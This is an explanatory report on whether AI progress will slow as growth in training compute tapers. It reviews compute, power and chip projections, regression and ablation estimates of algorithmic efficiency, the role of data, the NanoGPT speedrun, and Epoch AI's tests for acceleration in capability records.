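Epoch AI based its power estimate on Meta's Llama 3.1, which needed 27 megawatts to train. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations is 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times more energy-efficient, 8-bit numbers to double efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would reduce the power needed by a factor of 24, to about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 gigawatts.

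Training compute has since grown fast enough to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030, which would take growth of only 3× a year from Grok 4. However, the measured rate of 5× a year is weak evidence about the latest models, because compute figures for leading companies' models have been scarce since early 2025.

Data centres are easier to observe, partly from satellite images. Since mid-2024 the record power capacity of a single site has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The largest sites are now around 1 gigawatt. At that pace, a site would reach 5 gigawatts, the top of the range projected in 2024 for 2030, in about two years. Construction has also beaten some expectations. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* cited Meta's Hyperion site as an example of a four- to five-year project, due in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI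 now expects the site to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, though that is still a plan.

Hyperion would be about 2.5 times as powerful as the largest site of November 2026. Reaching that level in 14 months would mean that the record for the most powerful site doubles every 11 months. Epoch AI measured a doubling every seven months from August 2024 to mid-2026. Unless companies announce more sites, the record will grow more slowly than it did in that period.

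Chip production has also grown quickly, but more slowly than at the start of the boom. The computing power of new chips grew about 6× in 2023 and has grown 2.5× a year since 2024. Epoch AI found signs of a further slowdown, but they were not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation. Memory was one of the main bottlenecks in the 2024 projection. Its share of the cost of AI chip components has since risen from 52% to 63%, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. That is consistent with a memory bottleneck, but it could also reflect the greater amount of memory in newer chips.

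The leading companies' compute has grown faster than this supply because they have taken a larger share of it. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's total triples, a 20% share doubles in two and a half years and passes 80% in five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the whole industry.

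Keeping up 4× growth would then require industry spending to grow 2.7-fold a year, given that price-performance rises 1.49× a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, a little under 1% of world output, spending would reach about $7 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks this is possible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that compute, investment, data and energy will keep growing to 2030. It lists the most credible reasons for a break from these trends as a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, shortages of chips or power, and the automation of research. *Slowdown After 2028* forecasts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. Growth would then fall from today's 5× a year to between 1.5× and 1.7×, about what better chips would provide if spending stopped rising.

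## Statistical estimates of how much algorithms contribute to AI progress

If growth in training compute falls to 1.5× a year, AI progress will slow by an amount that depends on how much compute contributes to it now. Better methods also contribute, but nobody can count them the way Epoch AI counts chips. Researchers instead measure how much AI has improved, subtract the part they attribute to compute, and credit the rest to algorithmic efficiency.

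### Growth accounting

Economists have worked this way since the 1950s. In 1957 Robert Solow compared growth in US output with growth in labour and capital. Output had grown much faster than these inputs could explain, and he attributed the difference, now known as the *Solow residual*, to technical change. Moses Abramovitz, who had found a similar gap a year earlier, called it a measure of economists' ignorance, because it contains everything they failed to measure.

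Researchers divide the growth of AI's effective compute (training compute × algorithmic efficiency) between its two factors. Gains in the two multiply, as Hernandez and Brown (2020) point out in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. If compute grows 4× a year and efficiency 3×, effective compute grows 12×. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 56% of that growth (ln 4 / ln 12) and efficiency for 44%. If compute growth then dropped to 1.5× a year while efficiency kept growing 3×, effective compute would grow at 61% of its old pace on that scale. If efficiency grew 10× a year throughout, the same drop would leave 73% of the old pace.

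Solow could weight labour and capital by their shares of national income. AI researchers have no such data on how much extra compute improves capability, and their results depend heavily on the figure they use. If ten times the compute adds 12 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a fivefold yearly increase in compute accounts for 8.4 of the 14 points the index gains each year. Better methods account for the other 5.6, which is what a 2.9-fold increase in compute would add. But if ten times the compute adds only 8 points, better methods account for 8.4 points, equivalent to an 11-fold increase in compute.

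The historical trend reveals little about which value is right, because compute has risen steadily with time, as solar panel production did.

### A scaling law in which methods improve

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, produced the estimate that most later work starts from. They collected test results for over 400 language models from 2012 to 2023, measured on standard collections of text such as Wikipedia articles, and had enough information to use 231 of them. They began with a scaling law that treats model size and data separately:

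*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^*α* + *B* / *D*^*β*.

Here *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. They replaced *N* with *N* · e^(*nt*) and *D* with *D* · e^(*dt*). A model built in year *t* therefore performs like an older one that was e^(*nt*) times larger and was trained on e^(*dt*) times as many tokens.

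Training compute is roughly 6 · *N* · *D*, so if better methods make effective model size grow at rate *n* and effective data at rate *d*, effective compute grows at rate *n* + *d*. For example, if effective size doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of this formula by fitting each to all but one of the models and testing how well it predicted the model left out. Their preferred version gives a doubling time of 8.4 months (95% interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months), which means efficiency grew about 2.7× a year (1.8× to 6.3×). Pooling the ten best versions hardly changes the middle estimate but widens the interval to 1.5–17.6 months, and the lower end would mean growth of about 250× a year.

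Extrapolated over 2014 to 2023, the gains from better methods were equivalent to using about 22,000 times as much compute, while actual compute grew about a million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute therefore accounts for 58% of the combined growth. Ho and colleagues warn that no pair of models in their data shows a compute saving anywhere near 22,000-fold.

They also divided the fall in loss among its causes using *Shapley values*, which average each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could have changed. On this measure, larger models and datasets account for 60–95% of the improvement. The biggest advance in methods was the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. It improved performance as much as using about 7.2 times as much compute (interval 3.3 to 46), or about two years of ordinary progress in methods.

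The formula assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given time. If the developers with the best methods also train the largest models, the regression will attribute some of the benefit of better methods to size. If they train smaller models, it will underestimate the benefit of size. Parker Whitfill raised this objection, and Anson Ho concedes in Epoch AI's review of the evidence that the true growth rate could be as low as one-ninth of his paper's estimate.

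### Comparing models with the same recipe

One way around the link between compute and time is to compare models that a company trained at the same time, with the same methods and data, but in different sizes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does this with three generations of Meta's LLaMA models. The equation is

capability = *k* · ln(training compute) + *b*,

where *k* measures the effect of compute and *b* the quality of the methods and data. Within a generation *b* stays the same, so the differences between models reveal *k*. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, leaving out those trained to imitate larger ones, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Better methods and data therefore cut the compute needed for a given capability by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6× a year.

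The most capable models gained about 0.55 units a year in total, so methods and data accounted for a little over half of the progress. Compute would have to grow roughly 4.5× a year to account for the rest, which is close to its measured growth rate.

*k* comes from only twelve models, four in each generation, and small differences in *k* greatly change the estimated efficiency gain. The first two generations imply gains of 5× and 4× a year, but LLaMA 3.1 has a lower *k* and implies 20×. The paper casts doubt on that generation but gives no firm reason to exclude it. Including the error within each generation widens the range to between 1× and 50× a year.

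### Differences between companies and between models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, dropped the assumption that all developers are equally good. They used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Their regression is

ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = constant + *β* · log₁₀(compute) + period effect + company effect + model effect,

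where *y* is the score, adjusted for guessing. The left-hand side is the log-odds of a correct answer. Ten times the compute raises it by 0.79. Models released from mid-2024 onwards scored 0.69 higher than models from the first year with the same compute, so shared progress was worth 10^(0.69/0.79), or 7.5 times as much compute.

That is about 3.5× a year over the roughly 20 months between the middles of those periods. But in the regression, all of the gain came before mid-2024. The effect for the middle period was already 0.70, and the last period shows no further improvement, though the margins of error are wide. Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models, which first appeared in September 2024, so they may have missed much of the later progress.

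Companies differed widely in how efficiently they used compute. Microsoft's models matched those of small developers while using about a sixtieth of the compute, whereas DeepSeek's advantage was only 2.3-fold. Microsoft trained its Phi models largely on text written by other AI models, so part of a company's advantage probably comes from its data.

Compute efficiency varied even more among models from a single company than it improved across the industry. After allowing for compute, release period and company, a model at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. Some of this spread reflects specialisation, since a model tuned for programming may do badly on a general test, and some must come from errors in the compute figures. Whatever its causes, the spread makes one unusually efficient model weak evidence that methods in general have improved.

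Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the best models' performance to compute. The log-odds rose by 2.5 from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. Compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and company-specific technique 0.3, while the model effect subtracted 1.3 because GPT-4.5 was inefficient by OpenAI's standards.

This seems to contradict the *Rosetta Stone* result that methods and data supplied over half of frontier progress. Much of the difference may come from choosing GPT-4.5 as the end point. Six months later GPT-5 did better with less training compute, so growth in compute cannot explain that improvement. The compute figure for GPT-4.5, about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, is also an outside estimate, and it is eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, the largest known run. If GPT-4.5 used no more than Grok 4, compute's contribution falls from 2.9 to about 2.2. But when Mertens and colleagues repeated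 the analysis without the models whose compute figures came from this source, compute still dominated at the frontier.

### Falling prices for the same score

Prices are another measure of efficiency, and they are public even when training compute is secret. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 13 each year. In January 2025, an OpenAI o3 model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did so for 0.04 cents. The full report, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill.

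Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, by 75× a year, and the decline slows to 4.7× a year two years later. Companies may be able to charge a premium until competitors catch up, in which case part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins rather than technical gains.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate these causes using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They fitted the logarithm of price to score and date, keeping only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. They repeated the fit for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so sellers cannot charge much more than the cost of the hardware. They attributed the difference between the two rates of price decline to competition, divided the open-weight rate by the improvement in chips, and attributed what remained to algorithms.

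| Yearly factor | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME (competition mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| Total fall in price | 5.3× | 11.7× |
| Competition | 1.2× | 2.5× |
| Cheaper hardware | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3.2× | 3.3× |

On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 70% of the fall on the science test but 48% on the mathematics test. The competition row is the least certain, because companies with closed models may simply have improved faster at mathematics. The hardware row matters less, since using Epoch AI's newer figure of 49% a year for chips would lower the science estimate only from 3.2× to 3.1×.

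The choice of models affects the estimate far more. With all open-weight models included, the factor for algorithms on the science test is 0.85, which would mean efficiency got slightly worse. Gundlach and colleagues reply that buyers choose from the best available deals, and developers design many of the other models for different goals, such as speed.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, tracked 3,208 models from 86 providers across the wider market and found a much slower decline, with the quality-adjusted price per token roughly halving each year. The price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models use more tokens. When Zhu removed benchmarks whose questions had probably leaked into training data, the ranking of models barely changed, but the yearly rate of price decline changed by 0.49 log points, two-thirds of the original estimate. A benchmark that ranks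 models reliably can therefore still give a poor estimate of how fast they are improving.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats the 3.2× figure from prices as agreeing with estimates of training efficiency, and gives it half the weight in a pooled estimate. Steven Byrnes rejects this kind of comparison in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), because prices reflect the cost of running a model, not of training it. Developers can make a model about ten times cheaper to run by using ten to a hundred times more compute to train it, which lowers the price but also lowers training efficiency. Byrnes's objection seems right, so the similarity of the numbers should add little confidence in either estimate.

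### What else the leftover contains

Ho's best guess is that efficiency grows 10× a year, which would mean an almost million-fold gain between GPT-2 in 2019 and DeepSeek-V3 nearly six years later. But the two models have fairly similar designs, which is one reason he attributes so much of the gain to better data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that some methods save more compute in larger training runs, so growth in compute can look like progress in methods.

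*Distillation*, training a small model to imitate a larger one, inflates the leftover further. DistilBERT kept 97% of the original BERT model's performance with 3% of its training compute. Researchers usually count only the small model's training, so the compute spent on the large one appears as a gain in efficiency.

OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2, and seven years later Andrej Karpathy's nanochat matched it for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests roughly dividing this drop into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from software that uses the chips better, and 8× from better data. He chose these numbers to multiply to 600, so they show only that modest progress in algorithms is compatible with a huge fall in cost.

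Companies may count some gains twice in their own figures. Suppose a company buys more chips, and its utilisation falls from 60% to 40% because more chips are harder to coordinate. If engineers then restore it to 60%, they might report a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency. But an outsider who assumes constant utilisation has already counted that gain as growth in compute. Byrnes suspects this partly explains why Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put algorithmic progress at about 4× a year.

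### Catching up and moving the frontier

Efficiency can mean how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls, known as *catch-up efficiency*, or how much the best model improves because of better methods. Catch-up efficiency tends to be higher.

In *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, Aaron Scher groups models by capability and tracks the least compute that any model in each group needed. In several groups, that minimum fell by 16× to 26× a year. His overall guess is 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

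Each group has so few models that a single pair can produce an absurd estimate. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million, in a year. Scher therefore prefers the median across groups. He also lacks reliable compute figures for many proprietary models, and he expects this to make his estimates too low.

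Mertens and colleagues found a similar contrast within their own data. The compute needed to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold among major developers, and almost 8,000-fold when small developers were included. Shared progress and company technique contributed about equally to the 50-fold fall. That comparison ends with Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting down a larger model and training the

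smaller version to imitate the original. The compute figure appears to leave out the original's training.

Gundlach and colleagues found that running the top-scoring model on a benchmark became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, even as the price of reaching any fixed score fell. Among the models on their price-performance frontier, GPQA Diamond scores improved about half as fast when they held cost constant.

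Distillation probably explains much of why catching up is faster than advancing the frontier. It lets a developer cheaply copy an existing model's abilities, but the company with the best model has no better one to copy. Catch-up rates are useful for forecasting when smaller developers will match today's best models, but using them to forecast progress in the best models would greatly understate the effect of a slowdown in compute.

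## Experiments that retrain old and new AI recipes

Regressions compare models that companies have released, which differ in size, data, methods and date. Researchers can avoid this problem by training the models themselves. They take an old method and a new one, keep everything else the same, and measure how much compute each needs to reach the same loss. If the old method needs 3 × 10¹⁷ operations and the new one needs 10¹⁷, the new method reduces the compute needed by a factor of 3.

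Researchers repeat the comparison at several compute budgets because the saving may depend on the size of the training run. A method is *scale-independent* if it reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every budget, and *scale-dependent* if the factor changes. A scale-dependent method can keep raising measured efficiency for years after its invention simply because companies use it in larger runs.

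### What the small changes add up to

Hans Gundlach, Alex Fogelson and colleagues ran a broad set of such experiments for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They wanted to account for the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 that Ho and colleagues had estimated by regression.

They started with a small modern transformer and swapped its parts for older versions, a procedure called *ablation*. The parts were:

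- the activation function, a simple formula that the model applies to the numbers passing through it
- the method for keeping track of word order
- the normalisation that keeps numbers inside the model in a stable range
- the schedule for changing the size of training steps
- the optimiser, which turns the model's errors into adjustments.

Most of these parts saved less than a factor of two, and the choice of schedule made almost no difference.

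The parts also saved less together than their separate results suggested. Multiplying the individual savings, including the one from switching to a transformer, gives a factor of 21.7, but the measured saving was a factor of 7.9. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) reports that in the first version of the experiments, the changes made to transformers after 2017 should have saved a factor of 3.5 but saved only 1.3. The old parts probably worked well with each other, as the new ones do, so replacing just one did extra damage. Multiplying published improvements together will therefore overestimate the total.

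Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reported a similar result from a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Three well-known improvements together saved a factor of about 3.5.

Gundlach and Fogelson's team then included published estimates for three changes they had not tested. *Mixture of experts*, a design that uses only part of the model for each token, contributed a factor of 2, better data a factor of 3, and better ways of splitting text into tokens a factor of 1.6. This brought the total to about 76, which is 290 times smaller than 22,000.

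### Savings that grow with the training run

The team looked for the missing factor in the dependence on scale. Before transformers, most language models were *LSTMs* (long short-term memory networks), which read text one token at a time and carry a memory forward. The team trained LSTMs with up to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with up to 29 million, then fitted a scaling law to each:

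*L* = 1.9 + *A* / *C*^*a*.

The exponent *a* was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer's loss falls faster as compute *C* grows. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. The extrapolated gap at 2017 compute levels is 77-fold.

Setting the two losses equal shows how the gap grows:

*C*(LSTM) / *C*(transformer) = *k* · *C*(transformer)^(0.093/0.067 − 1),

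where *k* is a constant. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies the gap by 10^0.39, or about 2.4. A transformer built from older parts had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one's, so the later changes to its parts are nearly scale-independent.

A second scale-dependent gain came from correcting mistaken advice about how to divide compute between model size and training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. With ten times the compute, a developer who followed this advice would make the model 5.4 times as large but use only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, the DeepMind team that trained Chinchilla found that size and text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. Following the earlier advice wasted little compute in small runs but more in large ones. Gundlach and Fogelson's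 team calculated this gain from published scaling laws rather than measuring it, and assumed that developers had followed the earlier advice.

The table shows the savings extrapolated to a typical large training run of 2023, which used 1.3 × 10²² operations. The shares are on a logarithmic scale.

| Change | Compute saved | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and text | 3.7× | 16% |
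| Mixture of experts and smaller changes | 2.6× | 12% |
| All changes | 3,360× | 100% |

The total is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' estimate, but far closer to it than 76 is. On these figures, two scale-dependent changes accounted for 88% of the gain.

### A long extrapolation

The 3,360-fold figure depends heavily on the small difference between two exponents. When the team made that difference 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ operations as measured, the total ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. That range includes 22,000, so the experiments cannot show whether the regression estimate was too high. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain in every case the team tried.

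Anson Ho, who led the regression study, largely accepts that scale matters. But in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he objects that the experiments extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude. The advantage of transformers might grow more slowly, or faster, in runs larger than those tested.

Another weakness is uneven tuning, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and few have tried to do the same for LSTMs. The team tuned the size of the training steps separately for each type of network. It also dropped a standard LSTM setting that hurt performance, which cut the loss of one test model from 6.5 to 5.9. More tuning of this kind might narrow the gap further. In earlier work, Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that transformers also scale better than LSTMs on speech, but several other studies found that changing a network's design barely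 affects the exponent.

The experiments may also understate how much efficiency gains depend on scale. The team assumed that mixture of experts reduces the compute needed by a factor of 2 at every scale, but Forethought cites one study that found a factor of 7 for runs of 10²² operations and another that found a factor of 20 for runs of 10²⁰. Both studies found that the reduction grows with compute.

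### When compute growth looks like better methods

Suppose researchers had invented nothing after the modern transformer with mixture of experts, and companies had only trained larger versions each year, with compute growing about 4.1× a year, as it has for notable models. The efficiency of these models relative to an LSTM would still rise by about 63% a year, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They would stay twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer. Both measurements would be correct, but only the comparison with the ordinary transformer would show that invention had stopped.

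The same effect appears in the historical estimates. In the first version of the experiments, the total gain was 21,400-fold at 2025 compute levels but 155-fold for runs of 10¹⁸ operations. Small developers have therefore gained far less from better methods than large developers have.

When forecasting, slower compute growth therefore implies slower measured algorithmic progress too. In the earlier example, compute grows 4× a year and efficiency 3×. If a factor of 1.6 in the efficiency gain comes from using existing methods at larger scale, a drop in compute growth to 1.5× would shrink that factor to about 1.15. Effective compute would then grow at 47% of its old pace on a logarithmic scale, rather than the 61% expected if efficiency kept growing 3× a year.

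It is less clear how far this effect distorts Ho and colleagues' regression. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* pointed out that the regression's data include many models of different sizes from after 2018. If later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the regression should in principle find no progress. In practice, compute and time rose together so closely that the regression may not separate their effects well.

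Scale dependence also doesn't explain some recent progress well. Ho notes that capabilities improved in the year before his article without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data is a more likely explanation.

### Data against methods

Gundlach and Fogelson's team trained all its models on the same text, so its experiments could not measure the effect of better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) varied both the data and the model recipe, meaning the design and training settings. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe and a public data set. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an openly documented model. The data sets ran from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended, to Ultra-FineWeb, a much larger and more carefully filtered collection from the whole web. They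 then trained models using combinations of old and new recipes and data.

Loss is a poor way to compare models trained on different texts, because a model tends to predict text better when it resembles its training data. Patel and Han instead used scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. At 10¹⁹ operations, the newer data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and the newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Adding together one effect for the data and one for the recipe explained 88% of the variation in scores, so the two gains were mostly independent of each other.

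If the gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9× a year. Data accounts for about two-thirds of that total on a logarithmic scale. The comparison starts after the switch from LSTMs to transformers, so it leaves out the largest change in methods.

Patel and Han give several reasons why data quality may matter less for large models. A small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, while a large one can take in bad text and still learn from the rest. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a developer with a large budget would have to repeat it dozens of times, which works worse than using more text of lower average quality. This especially affects leading companies, which train models on up to 100 times as much text as would be best for training alone, to make them cheaper to run. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which found that with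 enough compute, not filtering at all works best.

Larger runs might gain less from filtering but more from the size of the newer collections. By the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 10¹⁹ operations needs about 6 billion tokens, which OpenWebText, the 2019 dataset, can supply. A run a hundred times larger needs about 60 billion, so a developer limited to OpenWebText would have to go through it more than six times.

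The low figure for recipes may understate the value of research on methods. According to Patel and Han, much of that research made larger runs possible rather than reducing the compute a given run needs. Large models can run out of memory or become unstable during training, and methods that prevent this save little compute in a small experiment where neither problem arises.

The choice of test also matters, because filtered educational text resembles exam questions and may help more with multiple-choice benchmarks than with other tasks. Gundlach raises this concern about similar comparisons in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026). He suspects that better text, with the amount held fixed, improved efficiency by a factor of only 2 to 4 over roughly the same period. He also suspects that OpenAI lost much of GPT-2's potential efficiency by training it on the same text about ten times.

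Part of the dispute is about what to count. Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, divides what people call algorithmic progress into five groups:

- changes to the core learning method, which he thinks have saved less than a factor of 10 since 2018, apart from the transformer itself
- methods that let models handle long texts
- software tuned to particular chips, which has a ceiling because nobody can use more than 100% of a chip's speed
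- better data, including text written by other models
- changes such as reinforcement learning, whose value he thinks a compute saving does not capture.

Commenters disputed both the estimate and the categories. One listed 15 methods that Gundlach and Fogelson's team had not tested, and put the saving from the Muon optimiser alone at a factor of about 2. A team member replied that the team knew of these methods but had set out to explain only the period up to 2023. Another commenter argued that text written by AI belongs under algorithms, because a better algorithm produces better text. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned Go from games it played against itself.

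These labels affect forecasts because a limited supply of human text would hold back progress that depends on finding and filtering it, but may not hold back progress from methods that generate new training material. Patel and Han did not test generated material, and they warn that pretraining progress could stall if it doesn't help much.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

Most companies keep their improvements secret, but the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, has left a detailed record of how small improvements accumulate. Contestants try to train a language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. The main contest uses a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. Everyone trains on the same data set, so any gain comes from methods or software rather than better data.

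METR (2026) examined 77 training-speed records that 36 people set between May 2024 and March 2026. Training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold improvement, with the average record cutting the time by about 4%. A METR researcher sorted the records by originality with help from Claude. Fairly simple changes, such as adjusting settings or adopting a new software library, together made training about 21 times faster.

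A 31-fold gain in 22 months is about 6.5× a year, but this greatly overstates the pace of invention because contestants started from a 2019 model design and could immediately use five years of published research. Only one of the first 20 records was based on an idea from the contest itself, compared with a third of the later ones. Gundlach spreads the reduction in training operations over 2019 to 2026 and gets about 1.6× a year. A sudden run of improvements can come from people adopting old ideas all at once.

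The answer also depends on what researchers count. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. METR traces a similar figure to an analysis that includes software improvements for using the same chips more efficiently, and contrasts it with Gundlach's estimate of a 75-fold fall in cost.

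It is uncertain how well the contest represents leading companies' work. Some tricks work only for one size of model, and a method that helps only in huge training runs could never set a record. But Muon, which began in the contest, later helped train the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Gundlach also found that the contest's improvements worked almost as well on a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

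AI agents share the credit for four of the records. METR judged none of their ideas to be deep, but four cases are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people do.

### Would the methods have appeared without the compute?

Researchers developed AI methods while compute was growing quickly, which probably influenced which methods they looked for and kept. A method that helps only in large runs is attractive to someone who expects a much larger budget next year. Gundlach acknowledges that his team tested the changes that had historically been most important, which favours methods that scale well. If compute had stayed fixed, researchers might have put more effort into methods for small runs, and the 155-fold gain at 10¹⁸ operations might have been larger.

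Growing compute also makes large-scale methods easier to find. Forethought argues that if nobody had discovered the transformer until 2026, even a badly built one would have beaten an LSTM so clearly that researchers could hardly have missed it. Byrnes makes a similar point about researchers' mistake in balancing model size against the amount of training text, which they corrected soon after runs became large enough for it to matter. Finding that mistake also took a series of expensive training runs.

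Tom Davidson has objected that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress did not slow when few organisations could afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use hundreds of H100 GPUs, enough to reveal many gains that depend on scale.

This dispute matters most for predicting what would happen if AI systems took over AI research while the supply of chips stayed nearly fixed. If past efficiency gains needed growing compute, forecasters who extrapolate from them will overestimate future progress in that scenario. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts this argument but thinks the error is small if companies measure progress often.

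He illustrates it with invented numbers. A company trains its best model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 methods would need 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model, so the company reports a 3.3-fold gain in efficiency. To remove the effect of growing compute, it should instead test the 2026 methods in a run of 10²⁵ operations. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match that result, the gain at fixed compute is 2.5-fold.

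On a logarithmic scale, three-quarters of the reported gain remains. If the company compared its methods every three months, compute would grow only about 1.3-fold between comparisons, so each new method would get credit for little more than it saved when it was introduced. But regressions that span a decade can credit the transformer with savings that appeared only after years of growth in compute.

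Davidson is guessing how companies measure their progress, and he asks them to publish the comparisons. Even frequent measurement would not show whether companies could have found the new methods without larger experiments. To test that, a company would have to hold some researchers' compute fixed for a year or more and see how much those researchers still discovered.

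## Tests for changes of pace in public AI capability records

Retraining experiments measure how much compute a method saves, but they can't show whether overall AI progress has sped up. Researchers need records of many companies' models over several years to test that. The main public records are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizons, and both seem to have started rising faster in 2024.

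### Eight curves and four measures

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested four measures for a change of pace. Two were the ECI and the logarithm of the time horizon. Epoch AI built the other two, one from several mathematics benchmarks and one from WeirdML, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems. It fitted eight curves to each measure.

| Curve | Capability *y* at time *t* |
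|---|---|
| Single line | *a* + *bt* |
| Reasoning split | one line for reasoning models, another for the rest |
| Line with an optional break | one line, or two if the data favour a break |
| Log-augmented line | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* · ln *t*) |
| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² |
| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* above 1 |
| Exponential | *a* + *b* · e^(*ct*) |
| Hyperbola | *a* + *b* / (*t*₀ − *t*), which becomes infinite at *t*₀ |

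Judging curves by how closely they fit past data would unfairly favor the more flexible ones. Suppose an index really rises by 5 points every six months, but the fifth reading is 3 points too high by chance, so the record is 0, 5, 10, 15, 23. A quadratic fits this record better than a straight line, with a sum of squared errors of 1.0 instead of 3.6. The true value six months later is 25. The line forecasts 27.4 and the quadratic 30.4, so the quadratic's error is more than twice as large.

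Epoch AI therefore ran a series of hindcasts. For the ECI, it first fitted every curve to data up to June 2024 and measured the errors on later models. It then added the later observations one at a time, refitting the curves and measuring the errors each time. The main score was the typical error over the six months after each cutoff, a horizon Epoch AI had chosen in advance. A curve that bends to follow noise does badly on this test because the noise doesn't continue, but one that bends because progress has sped up does well if the faster progress lasts.

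Fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models.

Several other accelerating curves also did well on each measure. To check how stable the rankings were, Epoch AI repeated the comparison, dropping one observation at a time, or a tenth of the record at a time for daily data. Any curve that beat the top-ranked one in at least 5% of these reruns remained a candidate. Epoch AI calls this an approximate technique rather than a formal test, and concludes that it cannot determine a precise growth rate.

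That uncertainty matters little for forecasts six months ahead but a lot for longer ones. Suppose the ECI rises by a steady 14 points a year on one curve, and on another it starts at that pace but the annual rate increases by 3 points each year. After six months the curves are 0.4 points apart, well within the error for a single model. After three years they are 13.5 points apart, almost a year's progress at the steady pace.

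Testing on later data doesn't remove hindsight either. Epoch AI drew up its list of curves in 2026, when the success of reasoning models was well known. A forecaster in mid-2024 would have had no reason to draw a separate line for them.

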